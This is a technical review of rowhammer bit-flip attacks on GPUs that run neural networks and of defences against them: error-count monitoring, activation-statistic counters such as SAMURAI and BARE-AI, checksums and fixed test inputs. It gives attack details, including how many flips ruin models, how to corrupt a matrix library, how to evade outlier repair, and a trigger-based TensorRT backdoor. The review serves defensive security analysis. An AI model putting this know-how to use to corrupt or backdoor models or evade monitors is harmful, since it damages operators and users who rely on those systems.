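Rowhammer works because memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. Each time a chip opens a row to read it, the neighbouring rows lose a little charge. The chip regularly restores every row (every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory of many workstation GPUs), so the attacker has to flip a bit before the next restore.

Researchers had known about bit-flip attacks on ordinary computer memory for more than a decade before *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated one on a separate graphics card. The team found eight bits they could flip on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. Flipping one critical bit in a single weight was enough to ruin an image classifier. The team found no flips on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080.

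In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the tables that record which program owns which part of GPU memory. An ordinary program could then read and change other programs' data, and from there take control of the host. An attacker who controls the host can also tamper with the monitoring software, which breaks one of ShadowScope's assumptions.

Error correction still stopped these attacks, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way past it. With error correction off, the method flipped between about 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs. The best earlier GPU attack flipped 758, and one of the strongest attacks on ordinary memory flipped 550,000. With so many flips, several are likely to fall in the same small block, where error correction can repair only one wrong bit. The researchers took control of the host through an A6000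 even with error correction on.

All four GPUs use GDDR6 memory and belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation. GPUThor caused no bit flips on the newer GDDR6 cards the researchers tried, or on GPUs with HBM, the stacked memory in large data-center accelerators. A different access pattern might still work on those GPUs.

ShadowScope's hammering test ran on an RTX 4060, a newer Ada-generation GPU. Almusaddar and colleagues report no flipped bits from the test, and GPUBreach found none on another Ada GPU. The near-perfect detection rate therefore applies to a memory access pattern that may have done no damage, and an attack that works might use a different one.

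### One changed instruction

The GPUBreach attack also allows subtler kernel tampering than skipping a layer. Lin and colleagues disabled a single branch instruction in NVIDIA's matrix library while the library was in GPU memory. This cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. AlexNet ran 1.3% slower, and the other four ran 3% to 7% faster.

The same kernels still run in the same order, so a list of kernels would look normal. ShadowScope might detect a change in the instruction counts, but nobody has tested it on this attack. A correlation threshold of 0.8 allows differences of a few percent. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy would show no differences, and users can't normally inspect the code in GPU memory.

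An operator could expose this attack much more simply by regularly submitting ten images with known answers. An accuracy of 0.1% is no better than guessing among the classifiers' 1,000 classes, so they would get nearly all ten wrong.

That test works less well against changes that affect only certain inputs. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in ordinary computer memory to plant backdoors that mostly preserved a model's accuracy on normal images.

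### During and after the hammering

Hardware counters can show a hammering attack on memory while it is under way, but they can't show the changed weight it leaves behind, so later readings won't reveal an attack that the monitor missed.

The time available for detection has shrunk. On an A6000 with error correction off, an attack using GPUHammer's access pattern needed almost 22 hours to take control of the host, most of it spent searching for a suitable bit. With GPUThor, the whole attack took about 66 seconds, though a monitor that reads the counters once a second would still get dozens of readings. With error correction on, the search took about four days, which gives the operator more time, but the final stage took less than two minutes.

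Hammering may also be hard to spot in the usual memory readings. It opens rows very often but transfers little data. The hammering programs in these studies access about 24 rows every 1.9 microseconds. If each access fetches 32 bytes, the traffic is

24 × 32 bytes / 1.9 microseconds ≈ 0.4 GB per second

An A6000 can move 768 GB per second, so this traffic uses about 0.05% of its capacity. The memory activity DCGM reports would barely change on a GPU that was also running a large model. On an idle GPU, the steady stream of cache misses might stand out. ShadowScope took much more frequent readings on a GPU with little else running, which would have made the disturbance easier to detect.

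Counting how often each row opens would be a more direct test, but none of the 82 Volta events does this. The specification for DDR5, a type of ordinary computer memory, includes a scheme in which the memory chip itself counts how often each row opens, so that it can protect the neighbouring rows in time. *GPUHammer* and GPUThor recommend similar protection for GPU memory.

What the counters show also depends on who reads them. In the GPUHammer attack, the attacker and the victim took turns on the GPU, typically for a quarter of a second each. A monitor inside the victim's program covers only that program's kernels, so it would probably miss hammering during the attacker's turns. The operator's readings for the whole GPU cover both programs' turns.

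Separating customers can prevent the problem. According to *GPUHammer*, NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature can partition a GPU so that different users' data stays in separate parts of the memory, and one user can't hammer the rows next to another's. Confidential computing has the same effect because it gives each customer a whole GPU.

### What memory error counts add

Memory error counts respond to the bit flips an attack causes. Lin and colleagues worked out that the A6000 has one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. What an operator sees depends on how many bits in a block have flipped.

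| Flipped bits in a block | What the GPU does | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| One | Repairs the bit | The corrected error count rises |
| Two | Detects the error but can't repair it; stops all programs | An uncorrected error, followed by a reset |
| Three | May mistake the error for a single flip and change a fourth bit | The corrected error count rises, although the data is wrong |
| Any number, with error correction off | Uses the wrong data | Nothing |

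In the GPUThor tests, the GPU reported the three-bit case as a corrected error, which looks like a successful repair, but The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes it as leaving no trace. Over about four days of hammering with error correction on, the researchers found 94 uncorrected errors and only one silent one. An attacker will therefore usually cause many visible errors before a silent one, unless they take care to avoid the visible ones.

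After an uncorrected error, the GPU replaces the damaged row with a spare at the next reset. NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics* lists the number of replaced rows, along with flags for replacements that are pending or have failed. An A6000 has eight spare rows in each bank (a section of the memory). GPUThor used up all eight in one bank within 18 hours, and the GPU then reported itself as defective.

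These readings can warn of an attack but usually come too late to stop it. A GPU took up to 10 milliseconds to stop its programs after detecting an uncorrected error, and the attacker needed less than one millisecond of that time to gain control of the host. Reading the error count with nvidia-smi took 178 milliseconds. Monitoring has a better chance of catching the attacker during the search before the attack, when corrected errors accumulate for hours or days.

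Lin and colleagues found that the corrected error count became unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stopped rising. An operator who checks only the lifetime total could miss an attack that begins after that point. It is safer to record how fast the count rises and to investigate if it suddenly stops rising.

Many operators get no error counts because error correction is off. GPUBreach found two cloud companies that offered A6000 and A4000 GPUs with it off by default. Turning it on uses about 6% of the memory and slows programs by up to 10%. Newer memory, including HBM3 and GDDR7, also corrects errors inside the memory chips. This makes attacks harder, but it can repair single-bit flips before the GPU detects them, so an attack may produce fewer warnings.

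A rise in errors can have causes other than an attack. Radiation also flips bits, and *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* used a neutron beam to study such errors, including cases where several bits flipped together. Software can also report a false count. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* describes an H100 whose reported count of corrected errors in on-chip memory was 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. A driver update fixed the calculation.

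The opposite mistake is to treat an attack as a hardware fault. The health check described in Facebook Research's *row_remap* treats pending or failed row replacements as signs of defective memory that call for a reset or a new GPU. This is sensible maintenance, but if the operator does nothing else, the attacker can start again on the replacement.

OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing capacity among research institutions, passed on NVIDIA's updated advice after GPUThor. The advice is to turn on error correction but not rely on it alone, to restrict which parts of the host's memory the GPU can access, and to watch for corrected and uncorrected errors, unexpected resets and replaced memory rows.

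An operator can tell an attack from a fault by comparing when the errors occurred with the record of which jobs were running. A failing chip should keep producing errors no matter who uses it. If the errors stop when one customer leaves and begin on the next GPU that customer rents, the customer's program is the more likely cause.

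## Adding counters that record layers and activations

If a flipped bit gets past error correction, the damage appears in the model's activations, which none of the counters described so far records. SAMURAI, designed by Rahaman and colleagues, adds AI performance counters inside the accelerator to record statistics of each layer's output, such as how many values are zero. SAMURAI uses the counters to look for adversarial inputs. BARE-AI, a 2026 design from a group that also includes Rahaman and Bhunia, uses them to look for bit-flip attacks.

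### What the counters record

In both designs, the counters read the activations as each layer produces them. A small control circuit steps through the layers and saves the results in on-chip memory. Users can switch individual counters on or off. A machine-learning circuit next to the counters then reads the saved values and classifies the run as normal or abnormal.

The table below gives the main statistics for a tiny layer with eight activations: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4. In the last column, a corrupted weight turns the 4 into 40. In the formulas, a is an activation, N is the number of activations, and r is the matching value in a stored reference profile, which here is the normal run.

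| Statistic | Formula | Normal | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, μ | Σa / N | 1 | 5.5 |
| Variance, σ² | Σ(a − μ)² / N | 1.75 | 170.5 |
| Zero count | Number of activations equal to 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Sparsity | Share of activations that are zero or nearly zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy | −Σ p log₂ p | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Energy | Σa² | 22 | 1,606 |
| Kurtosis | Σ(a − μ)⁴ / (N × σ⁴) | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Cosine drift | 1 − Σar / √(Σa² × Σr²) | 0 | 0.12 |

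Entropy measures how evenly the activations spread over a set of value ranges, where p is the share of activations in each range. In the example, every distinct value has its own range. Kurtosis rises when a few extreme values account for most of the variation. Cosine drift measures how far the pattern of activations has moved from the reference profile.

The corrupted weight multiplies the energy by 73 but leaves sparsity and entropy unchanged, so a detector that used only those two measures would miss it. In one of the *BARE-AI* experiments, sparsity fell clearly under attack while entropy barely changed.

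Both designs also count each layer's multiplications and additions, but these totals are the same for an adversarial photograph as for a normal one.

Some of the statistics are much easier to build into a chip than others. The mean, variance and zero count need only running totals that a circuit can update as values arrive. Entropy needs a separate tally for each range of values. Cosine drift needs a reference to compare with, and the first layer of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, produces about 800,000 activations per image. The *BARE-AI* monitor has only a few kilobytes of memory, so it presumably stores a heavily compressed reference.

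### Locating the damage with the Activation Shift Index

Once the detector raises an alarm, *BARE-AI* uses the Activation Shift Index (ASI) to decide which layers to repair. The index is the average relative change in a layer's statistics:

ASI = (1/k) × Σ |(x − c) / (c + δ)|

k is the number of statistics, x is a statistic's current value, c is its value in clean runs, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a layer normally has a mean of 0.50, a variance of 0.20 and a sparsity of 0.60, and the counters now show 0.55, 0.24 and 0.45.

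| Statistic | Clean | Current | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Variance | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Sparsity | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The index is (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.18. The monitor subtracts the index the layer usually has in clean runs, because the statistics vary somewhat from input to input. It then flags the layers whose remaining shift is more than two standard deviations above average.

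Averaging can hide a change that affects only one statistic. If sparsity shifts by 0.25 and eight other statistics stay the same, the index is only 0.03. The index can also overstate a harmless change in a statistic that is normally close to zero, such as cosine drift. A rise from 0.001 to 0.003 counts as a relative change of 2, ten times the change in variance in the example.

Several damaged layers can also raise the threshold enough to escape detection if the average and standard deviation come from the layers of the attacked model, as the formula suggests. AlexNet, for example, has eight layers. If two of them shift by 1 and the rest don't shift, the average is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.43 and the threshold is 1.12, so the monitor flags neither. A single flip in an early layer can shift several layers because it changes the inputs of every later one.

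In an attacked ResNet-18, the first layer had the highest index. In BERT-Large, an older Google language model, a layer about a quarter of the way through the network had the highest index. The researchers don't report how often the flagged layers were the ones with flipped bits.

### SAMURAI's results on adversarial images

Rahaman and colleagues tested SAMURAI on three image classifiers (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and AlexNet) and three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST). They recorded each layer's statistics for normal images and for images altered with DeepFool, an attack that finds small changes to an image that change the model's classification. They then trained six kinds of classifier to tell the two sets of recordings apart, with accuracy between 90% and 98%. The best results came mostly from an LSTM, a small neural network that processes its inputs in order, so it can learn how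 one layer's statistics relate to the next layer's.

DeepFool may be unusually easy to detect this way. It pushes an image towards the nearest point where the model's answer changes, and stops soon after crossing it. This leaves the model's scores for the old and new answers nearly tied, which is uncommon for normal images. One of SAMURAI's statistics is the entropy of the model's output, which rises when the scores are close. An attacker could avoid this clue by altering the image a little more, until the model is confident in the wrong answer. The researchers tested no other attack and reported overall accuracy without a separate false alarm rate.

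An independent test with similar statistics had much worse results. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) monitored a small CIFAR-10 classifier using eight statistics, including the mean and sparsity of one layer, the largest activation in another, and the entropy of the output. Its detector learns each statistic's normal range for each class and raises an alarm if any value falls outside it. With false alarms at about 1%, it caught 1.3% of the FGSM images that had fooled the model and 16.1% of the PGD images.

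Part of the gap could arise because SAMURAI's classifiers learned from examples of the attack and had statistics from more layers, while TERMon learned only from normal images. The choice of metric also matters. When Sateesan and Dushku used output entropy alone to separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, it got a ranking score of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it caught only 2.8% of the house numbers at a 1% false alarm rate. SAMURAI could have a similar weakness that its accuracy figures don't show.

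SAMURAI's runtime overhead is also higher than reported. ResNet-34 took 1.05 seconds per image without monitoring and 1.269 seconds with it. The researchers report an overhead of 17.3% because they divide the extra 0.219 seconds by the monitored time. Dividing by the original time, as is usual, gives 20.9%. For ResNet-101, the largest network they timed, the overhead on CIFAR-100 is 26.1% instead of 20.7%. They attribute the extra time to the detector that analyses the counts, so the counters themselves may add little. Rahaman, Paria and colleagues, in *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses*, describe the counters as passive and low-overhead, but their readings must be analysed to be of any use for security.

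### How few flips ruin a model

Bit flips look like a more promising target because a few well-chosen ones can cause severe damage. Attackers find these bits by calculating how strongly each weight affects the model's errors. The next table shows results from *BARE-AI* for several models, including the image classifier ViT-B and three language models.

| Model | Flipped bits | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attacks detected correctly | Accuracy after repair |
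|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 10 | 83.4% | 11.2% | 98.3% | 81.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 15 | 69.8% | 0.1% | 97.8% | 67.4% |
| ViT-B | 20 | 85.0% | 25.0% | 93.0% | 81.0% |
| BERT-Large | 200 | 91.0% | 1.25% | 74.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100 | 67.3% | 22.0% | 82.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100 | 67.8% | 15.0% | 84.0% | 28.0% |

In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) measured a similar loss in ResNet-18, whose accuracy fell from about 70% to 0.18% after ten targeted bit flips. They also cite earlier work in which 100 random flips lowered a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

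Language models can be even more fragile than the table suggests. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, ruined models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights by flipping a single bit in each. Qwen3-14B's score on multiple-choice exam questions, for example, fell from 77% to zero, which is worse than guessing, presumably because the model no longer produced usable answers. They found 40 bits in that model that could each push it below the level of guessing, and the search took tens of minutes. However, they flipped the bits in software, and a real attacker would need one of those bits to be in a memory cell that hammering can flip.

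### Which flips the counters detect

The effect of flipping a bit depends on its position. A standard 32-bit number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent, which sets the scale, and 23 for its mantissa, which holds the digits. If a weight is 0.02, flipping the top exponent bit turns it into about 7 × 10³⁶. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.02, and flipping the top mantissa bit gives 0.028.

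*BARE-AI* reports detection accuracy for each group of bits:

- 95–98% for exponent bits
- 90–93% for the sign bit
- 70–75% for mantissa bits, with 15–20% of attacks missed and 10–15% of normal runs flagged

The low figure for mantissa bits is not very serious, because those flips usually do little harm. The false alarm rates are odd, though, at 2–3% for exponent bits and 10–15% for mantissa bits. A clean model has no flipped bits of either kind, so one detector with one threshold would have one false alarm rate. The researchers may have trained or tuned the detector separately for each group. An operator can't do that, because nobody knows in advance which bits an attacker will flip.

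The rates above also don't fit the results for random flips. If a flip is equally likely to hit any of the 32 bits, the rates imply an overall accuracy of 77–81% for one flip, but the reported accuracy in a separate test is 91.3%, with false alarms on 4.2% of normal runs.

Sateesan and Dushku found a much sharper division between harmful and harmless flips. They made 18 corrupted versions of their classifier, each with 1 to 500 random flips. Eight versions were as accurate as before, and the detector flagged about 1% of their images, no more than for the clean model. The other ten lost at least 49.6 percentage points of accuracy, and the detector flagged 66.5% to 100% of their images. None of the three versions with a single flip lost any accuracy or stood out in the statistics. It's hard to see how layer statistics could reveal 91% of single random flips in a larger model, where each weight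 matters less.

A damaged weight affects every later input, so a monitor can wait for repeated abnormal results before raising an alarm. Sateesan and Dushku's monitor raises one when two of the last three images look abnormal. If errors on different images are independent, this rule catches even their hardest-to-detect harmful case within twelve images at least 99% of the time. The rule would also reduce false alarms in the *BARE-AI* design, whose 3% false-alarm rate would otherwise cause about one false alarm every second on a camera that classifies 30 images per second.

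For language models, *BARE-AI* reports detection accuracies from 74% for BERT-Large to 95% for an 8-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B. The largest language model named in the results has about a billion weights, a tiny fraction of the size of the models a data-center GPU usually serves. *BARE-AI* also tests attackers who know which statistics the monitor uses and choose flips that keep those statistics normal. Against them, the detector was still right at least 93.8% of the time on image classifiers.

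### Repairing the weights

After flagging a layer, *BARE-AI* calculates how many standard deviations each weight lies from the layer's clean average. It resets any weight beyond a set limit to that average. The method stores only two numbers per layer, far less than a spare copy of the model, but it doesn't restore the weights' original values.

The repair works well when flips have turned small weights into huge ones. It worked badly on the language models, where Llama 3.2 1B recovered only from 22% to 27% and BERT-Large from 1.25% to 9%. The researchers explain that errors accumulate through the many layers and that an average value is a poor substitute for the correct one.

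Attackers can also avoid creating outliers. Guo and colleagues allow only flips that keep the weight within the layer's original range, so a filter that leaves all the original weights unchanged would also miss the corrupted one. A stricter filter would damage healthy weights. If the limit were three standard deviations and the weights were normally distributed, the repair would reset about 45,000 of the 16.8 million weights in the 4,096 × 4,096 layer from the earlier example, so a false alarm could harm a model that nobody had attacked.

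The repair results for image classifiers are also inconsistent. In one table, ResNet-18's accuracy falls to 29.3% under attack and recovers to 94.1% after repair, above its clean accuracy of 93.1%. Another table has the same image dataset and the same accuracy after the attack, but the model recovers only to 46.9%. ViT-B has a similar discrepancy. The higher numbers may measure something other than the repaired model's accuracy.

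### Software statistics and a smaller circuit

Nobody has yet measured an attack with a manufactured AI performance counter. Both research groups collected their statistics with hooks, which are functions that software calls whenever a layer finishes. The *BARE-AI* experiments ran on an ordinary RTX A6000 GPU. The results therefore apply to statistics that software calculates accurately. A counter with limited precision, a compressed reference profile and little time to read each activation might do worse.

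The detector in those experiments was much larger than the one proposed for the chip. It combined the votes of a random forest, another collection of decision trees and an LSTM. The reported hardware overhead is for a neural network with layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons, which has only a few hundred weights if it reads about 20 counters. The researchers describe this small network as a distilled version of the large detector, meaning that it was trained to imitate the large one, but they don't give its accuracy. The reported detection rate is therefore for a detector that won't be on the chip. When Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues simulated hardware faults in malware detectors, they found that small detectors can also be fragile.

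Another doubt concerns loss, which *BARE-AI* ranks among the statistics that helped its detector most. Loss measures how far a model's output is from the right answer, so calculating it normally requires a correct label. Unlike test images, a user's photograph doesn't come with one. With labels, detection would be easy, since a ResNet-18 that gets 99.9% of its answers wrong obviously isn't working. *BARE-AI* doesn't explain how a chip would calculate loss during normal use or report results without it.

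### Costs on the chip

*BARE-AI* uses design software to estimate the size of its circuits for a 28-nanometre manufacturing process. Its baseline is Eyeriss, a research accelerator whose published measurements it scales to the same process.

| Network | Accelerator area | Monitor area | Extra area | Extra energy | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2.26 mm² | 0.080 mm² | 3.5% | 2.4% | 9.7% |
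| ResNet-18 | 3.30 mm² | 0.131 mm² | 3.9% | 2.5% | 9.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.52 mm² | 0.155 mm² | 3.4% | 2.6% | 11.9% |
| VGG-16 | 6.78 mm² | 0.260 mm² | 3.8% | 2.5% | 9.3% |

The accelerator grows with the network in this calculation, but a real chip has a fixed size and takes longer to run a larger network. On the 2.26 mm² chip, the monitor for VGG-16 would add 11.5% to the area instead of 3.8%.

The times are also doubtful, because the unmonitored times are identical to four of those reported for SAMURAI, such as 0.62 seconds for AlexNet, although nobody built SAMURAI as a chip. It's unclear whether the 10% slowdown describes hardware. Using only 20 counters would reduce the slowdown to 6.3%, with a detection accuracy of 93.6%.

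The researchers point out that the monitor's overhead is the same whether an attacker flips one bit or a hundred, while error correction needs more check bits for every additional flip it must repair. This favors detection, but error correction restores the exact weights, and the monitor's overhead also grows with the number of layers and counters.

### Protecting the monitor and its readings

An attacker who can flip bits in the weights might also try to flip bits in the monitor. *BARE-AI* argues that rowhammer affects the dense external memory that holds the weights, whereas the monitor keeps its data in registers and a different type of memory on the chip. Users' programs can't address that memory, and only trusted firmware can change the monitor's settings. The monitor can also regularly compare its parameters with a stored fingerprint.

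This is a good defense against rowhammer, but the researchers also list lasers and sudden voltage changes as ways to flip bits, and those can affect memory on the chip. They suggest adding error correction to the monitor's few kilobytes of memory, or using three copies of the detector that vote. They describe such measures as adding essentially no overhead, but two more copies of the detector would take up 0.086 mm², which is more than the entire monitor for AlexNet. The researchers acknowledge that the design can't withstand compromised firmware or a malicious circuit added during manufacture.

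The statistics are sensitive. Dizani and colleagues warn that sparsity can reveal private data and help attackers design better adversarial inputs. In the *BARE-AI* design, the raw values never leave the chip, and the detector reports only whether it found an attack and, optionally, which layer looks damaged. Firmware can round the readings and average them over time before anyone uses them for diagnosis. The researchers haven't measured whether the counters leak information through the chip's power use.

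As with ShadowScope+, a yes-or-no result could suit confidential computing. But an attacker who can trigger the detector repeatedly can still learn which changes it tolerates. To make this harder, the design uses a different threshold on each device and checks at random times.

### Checksums and test inputs

An operator can look for changed weights without any new counters. A checksum is a short value calculated from a block of data, which usually changes if the data does. Li and colleagues designed one for models with 8-bit weights:

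1. Divide the weights into groups of, for example, 512, taking them from scattered positions in the layer.
2. Use a secret key to decide which weights to add and which to subtract, and calculate the total, M.
3. Keep two bits: whether M/128 and M/256, rounded down, are odd or even.
4. Recalculate the bits whenever the model loads the weights, and compare them with the stored ones.

Suppose the weights in a group total 1,000. Dividing by 128 and rounding down gives 7, which is odd. Flipping the most significant bit of one weight changes the total by 128. If the total rises to 1,128, the result becomes 8, which is even, so the checksum detects the change. A flip that adds only 16 brings the total to 1,016, and the result is still 7, so the checksum misses it. Missing such flips is often acceptable because targeted attacks mostly flip the most significant bit.

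On ResNet-18, the method found an average of 9.6 out of 10 targeted bit flips. It needed 5.6 KB of storage and added 1.8% to the running time in a simulation of a small processor. A standard checksum that also covers the less important bits took 36.4 KB and added about 10%. When the method finds a damaged group, it sets all the group's weights to zero, which restored accuracy from 0.18% to about 61%.

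Frequent checks of this kind take too much computation on language models because they have so many weights. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) instead runs a fixed test text through the model after each user's prompt and compares the last layer's output with a stored copy. With a text of about 200 tokens, this added between 1% and 7.7% to the running time. It detected more than 94% of single flips and nearly all multiple flips, including faults in caches and arithmetic circuits. The method can also calculate the exact original values of up to 50 damaged weights per layer, which is a much better repair than replacing them with an average. The repair uses stored data that takes up 1.9–5% as much memory as the model.

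Exact comparison works only if the same calculation always gives the same result. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) notes that GPUs can add numbers in a different order from run to run, which changes the last few bits of the result even without a fault. The operator would have to run the test with settings that keep the order fixed.

The same work also checks data that weight checksums don't cover, namely the stored intermediate results that language models reuse when several prompts start with the same text. It checks each block of these results before the GPU uses it, but a bit could still flip between the check and the GPU's read. Checking would also be slower on an ordinary graphics card than in the experiment, since each block, about 2.25 MiB for one model, would have to move to the CPU.

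If a check fails, software can help find the damage. *BitFlipScope* (2025) traces bit flips to individual layers and bits when a clean copy of the model is available for comparison. Without one, it can only narrow them down to a block of layers.

Checksums flag harmless bit flips as well as harmful ones. Sateesan and Dushku argue that this is a drawback for satellites and remote sensors, where reloading a model takes a lot of resources, and that monitoring the model's behaviour is more suitable there. A data-center operator would probably want to know about harmless flips too, since they may be an attacker's early attempts.

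| Method | What it checks | Reported detection | Reported cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Weights as they leave memory | 9.6 of 10 targeted flips | 1.8% more time | Less important bits; anything other than weights |
| Tahmasivand and colleagues | Output for a fixed test text | Over 94% of single flips | 1–7.7% more time | Attacks that respond only to certain inputs |
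| Sateesan and Dushku | Eight statistics for every input | 66.5–100% of images on damaged models | 7% of a small FPGA's logic, not counting the calculation of the statistics | Most adversarial images |
| *BARE-AI* | Statistics of every layer | 74–98% accuracy | About 10% more time, 3–4% more area | Small changes; accuracy of the actual circuit unknown |

Some attacks would escape most of these methods. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes a malicious add-on for NVIDIA's TensorRT, software that prepares models to run quickly. When an image contains a trigger, the add-on raises the score of the attacker's chosen class after the model has finished its calculations. The weights don't change, so a weight checksum finds nothing. Layer counters might also miss the attack, because the activations inside the model don't change except for any effect of the trigger itself. Checking the installed software files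 is a more direct defence.

### The case for new circuits

Speed alone is a weak reason to build these counters into a chip. The layer described at the beginning, with 4,096 outputs for each of 512 inputs, produces 2.1 million activations and takes 8.6 billion multiplications. Adding up the activations takes another 2.1 million operations, about 0.02% of the number of multiplications. An ordinary kernel could add them up and count zeros while it writes the results to memory.

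A stronger reason is that a circuit on the chip would keep working even if an attacker took control of the host and its monitoring software, as in GPUBreach. It could also check every input, whereas a fixed test text covers only the moments when it runs.

To justify the circuits, researchers would have to test the actual counters and the small detector together, at least on an FPGA. Sateesan and Dushku's decision circuit runs on an FPGA and gives an answer in two clock cycles, but a processor still calculates the eight statistics in software. The test should also include ordinary performance counters, checksums and test inputs on the same model, at the same low false alarm rate, so that an operator can tell how much the new counters add.

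Normal changes in the inputs need testing as well. Sateesan and Dushku's detector flagged 76.2% of images whose contrast had been strongly altered, although no one had attacked the model. Fog or dusk could have a similar effect on a camera's images. *BARE-AI* lists this kind of change as future work, along with tests on an FPGA or a finished chip.

Both designs are aimed mainly at small devices, where one accelerator processes one input at a time. On a data-center GPU, more than a hundred multiprocessors share the work of each layer, so each would need counters and the chip would have to combine the results. Damaged weights would still affect every input in a batch, but batching would dilute a single adversarial input's effect on the statistics unless the counters kept separate ones for each request.
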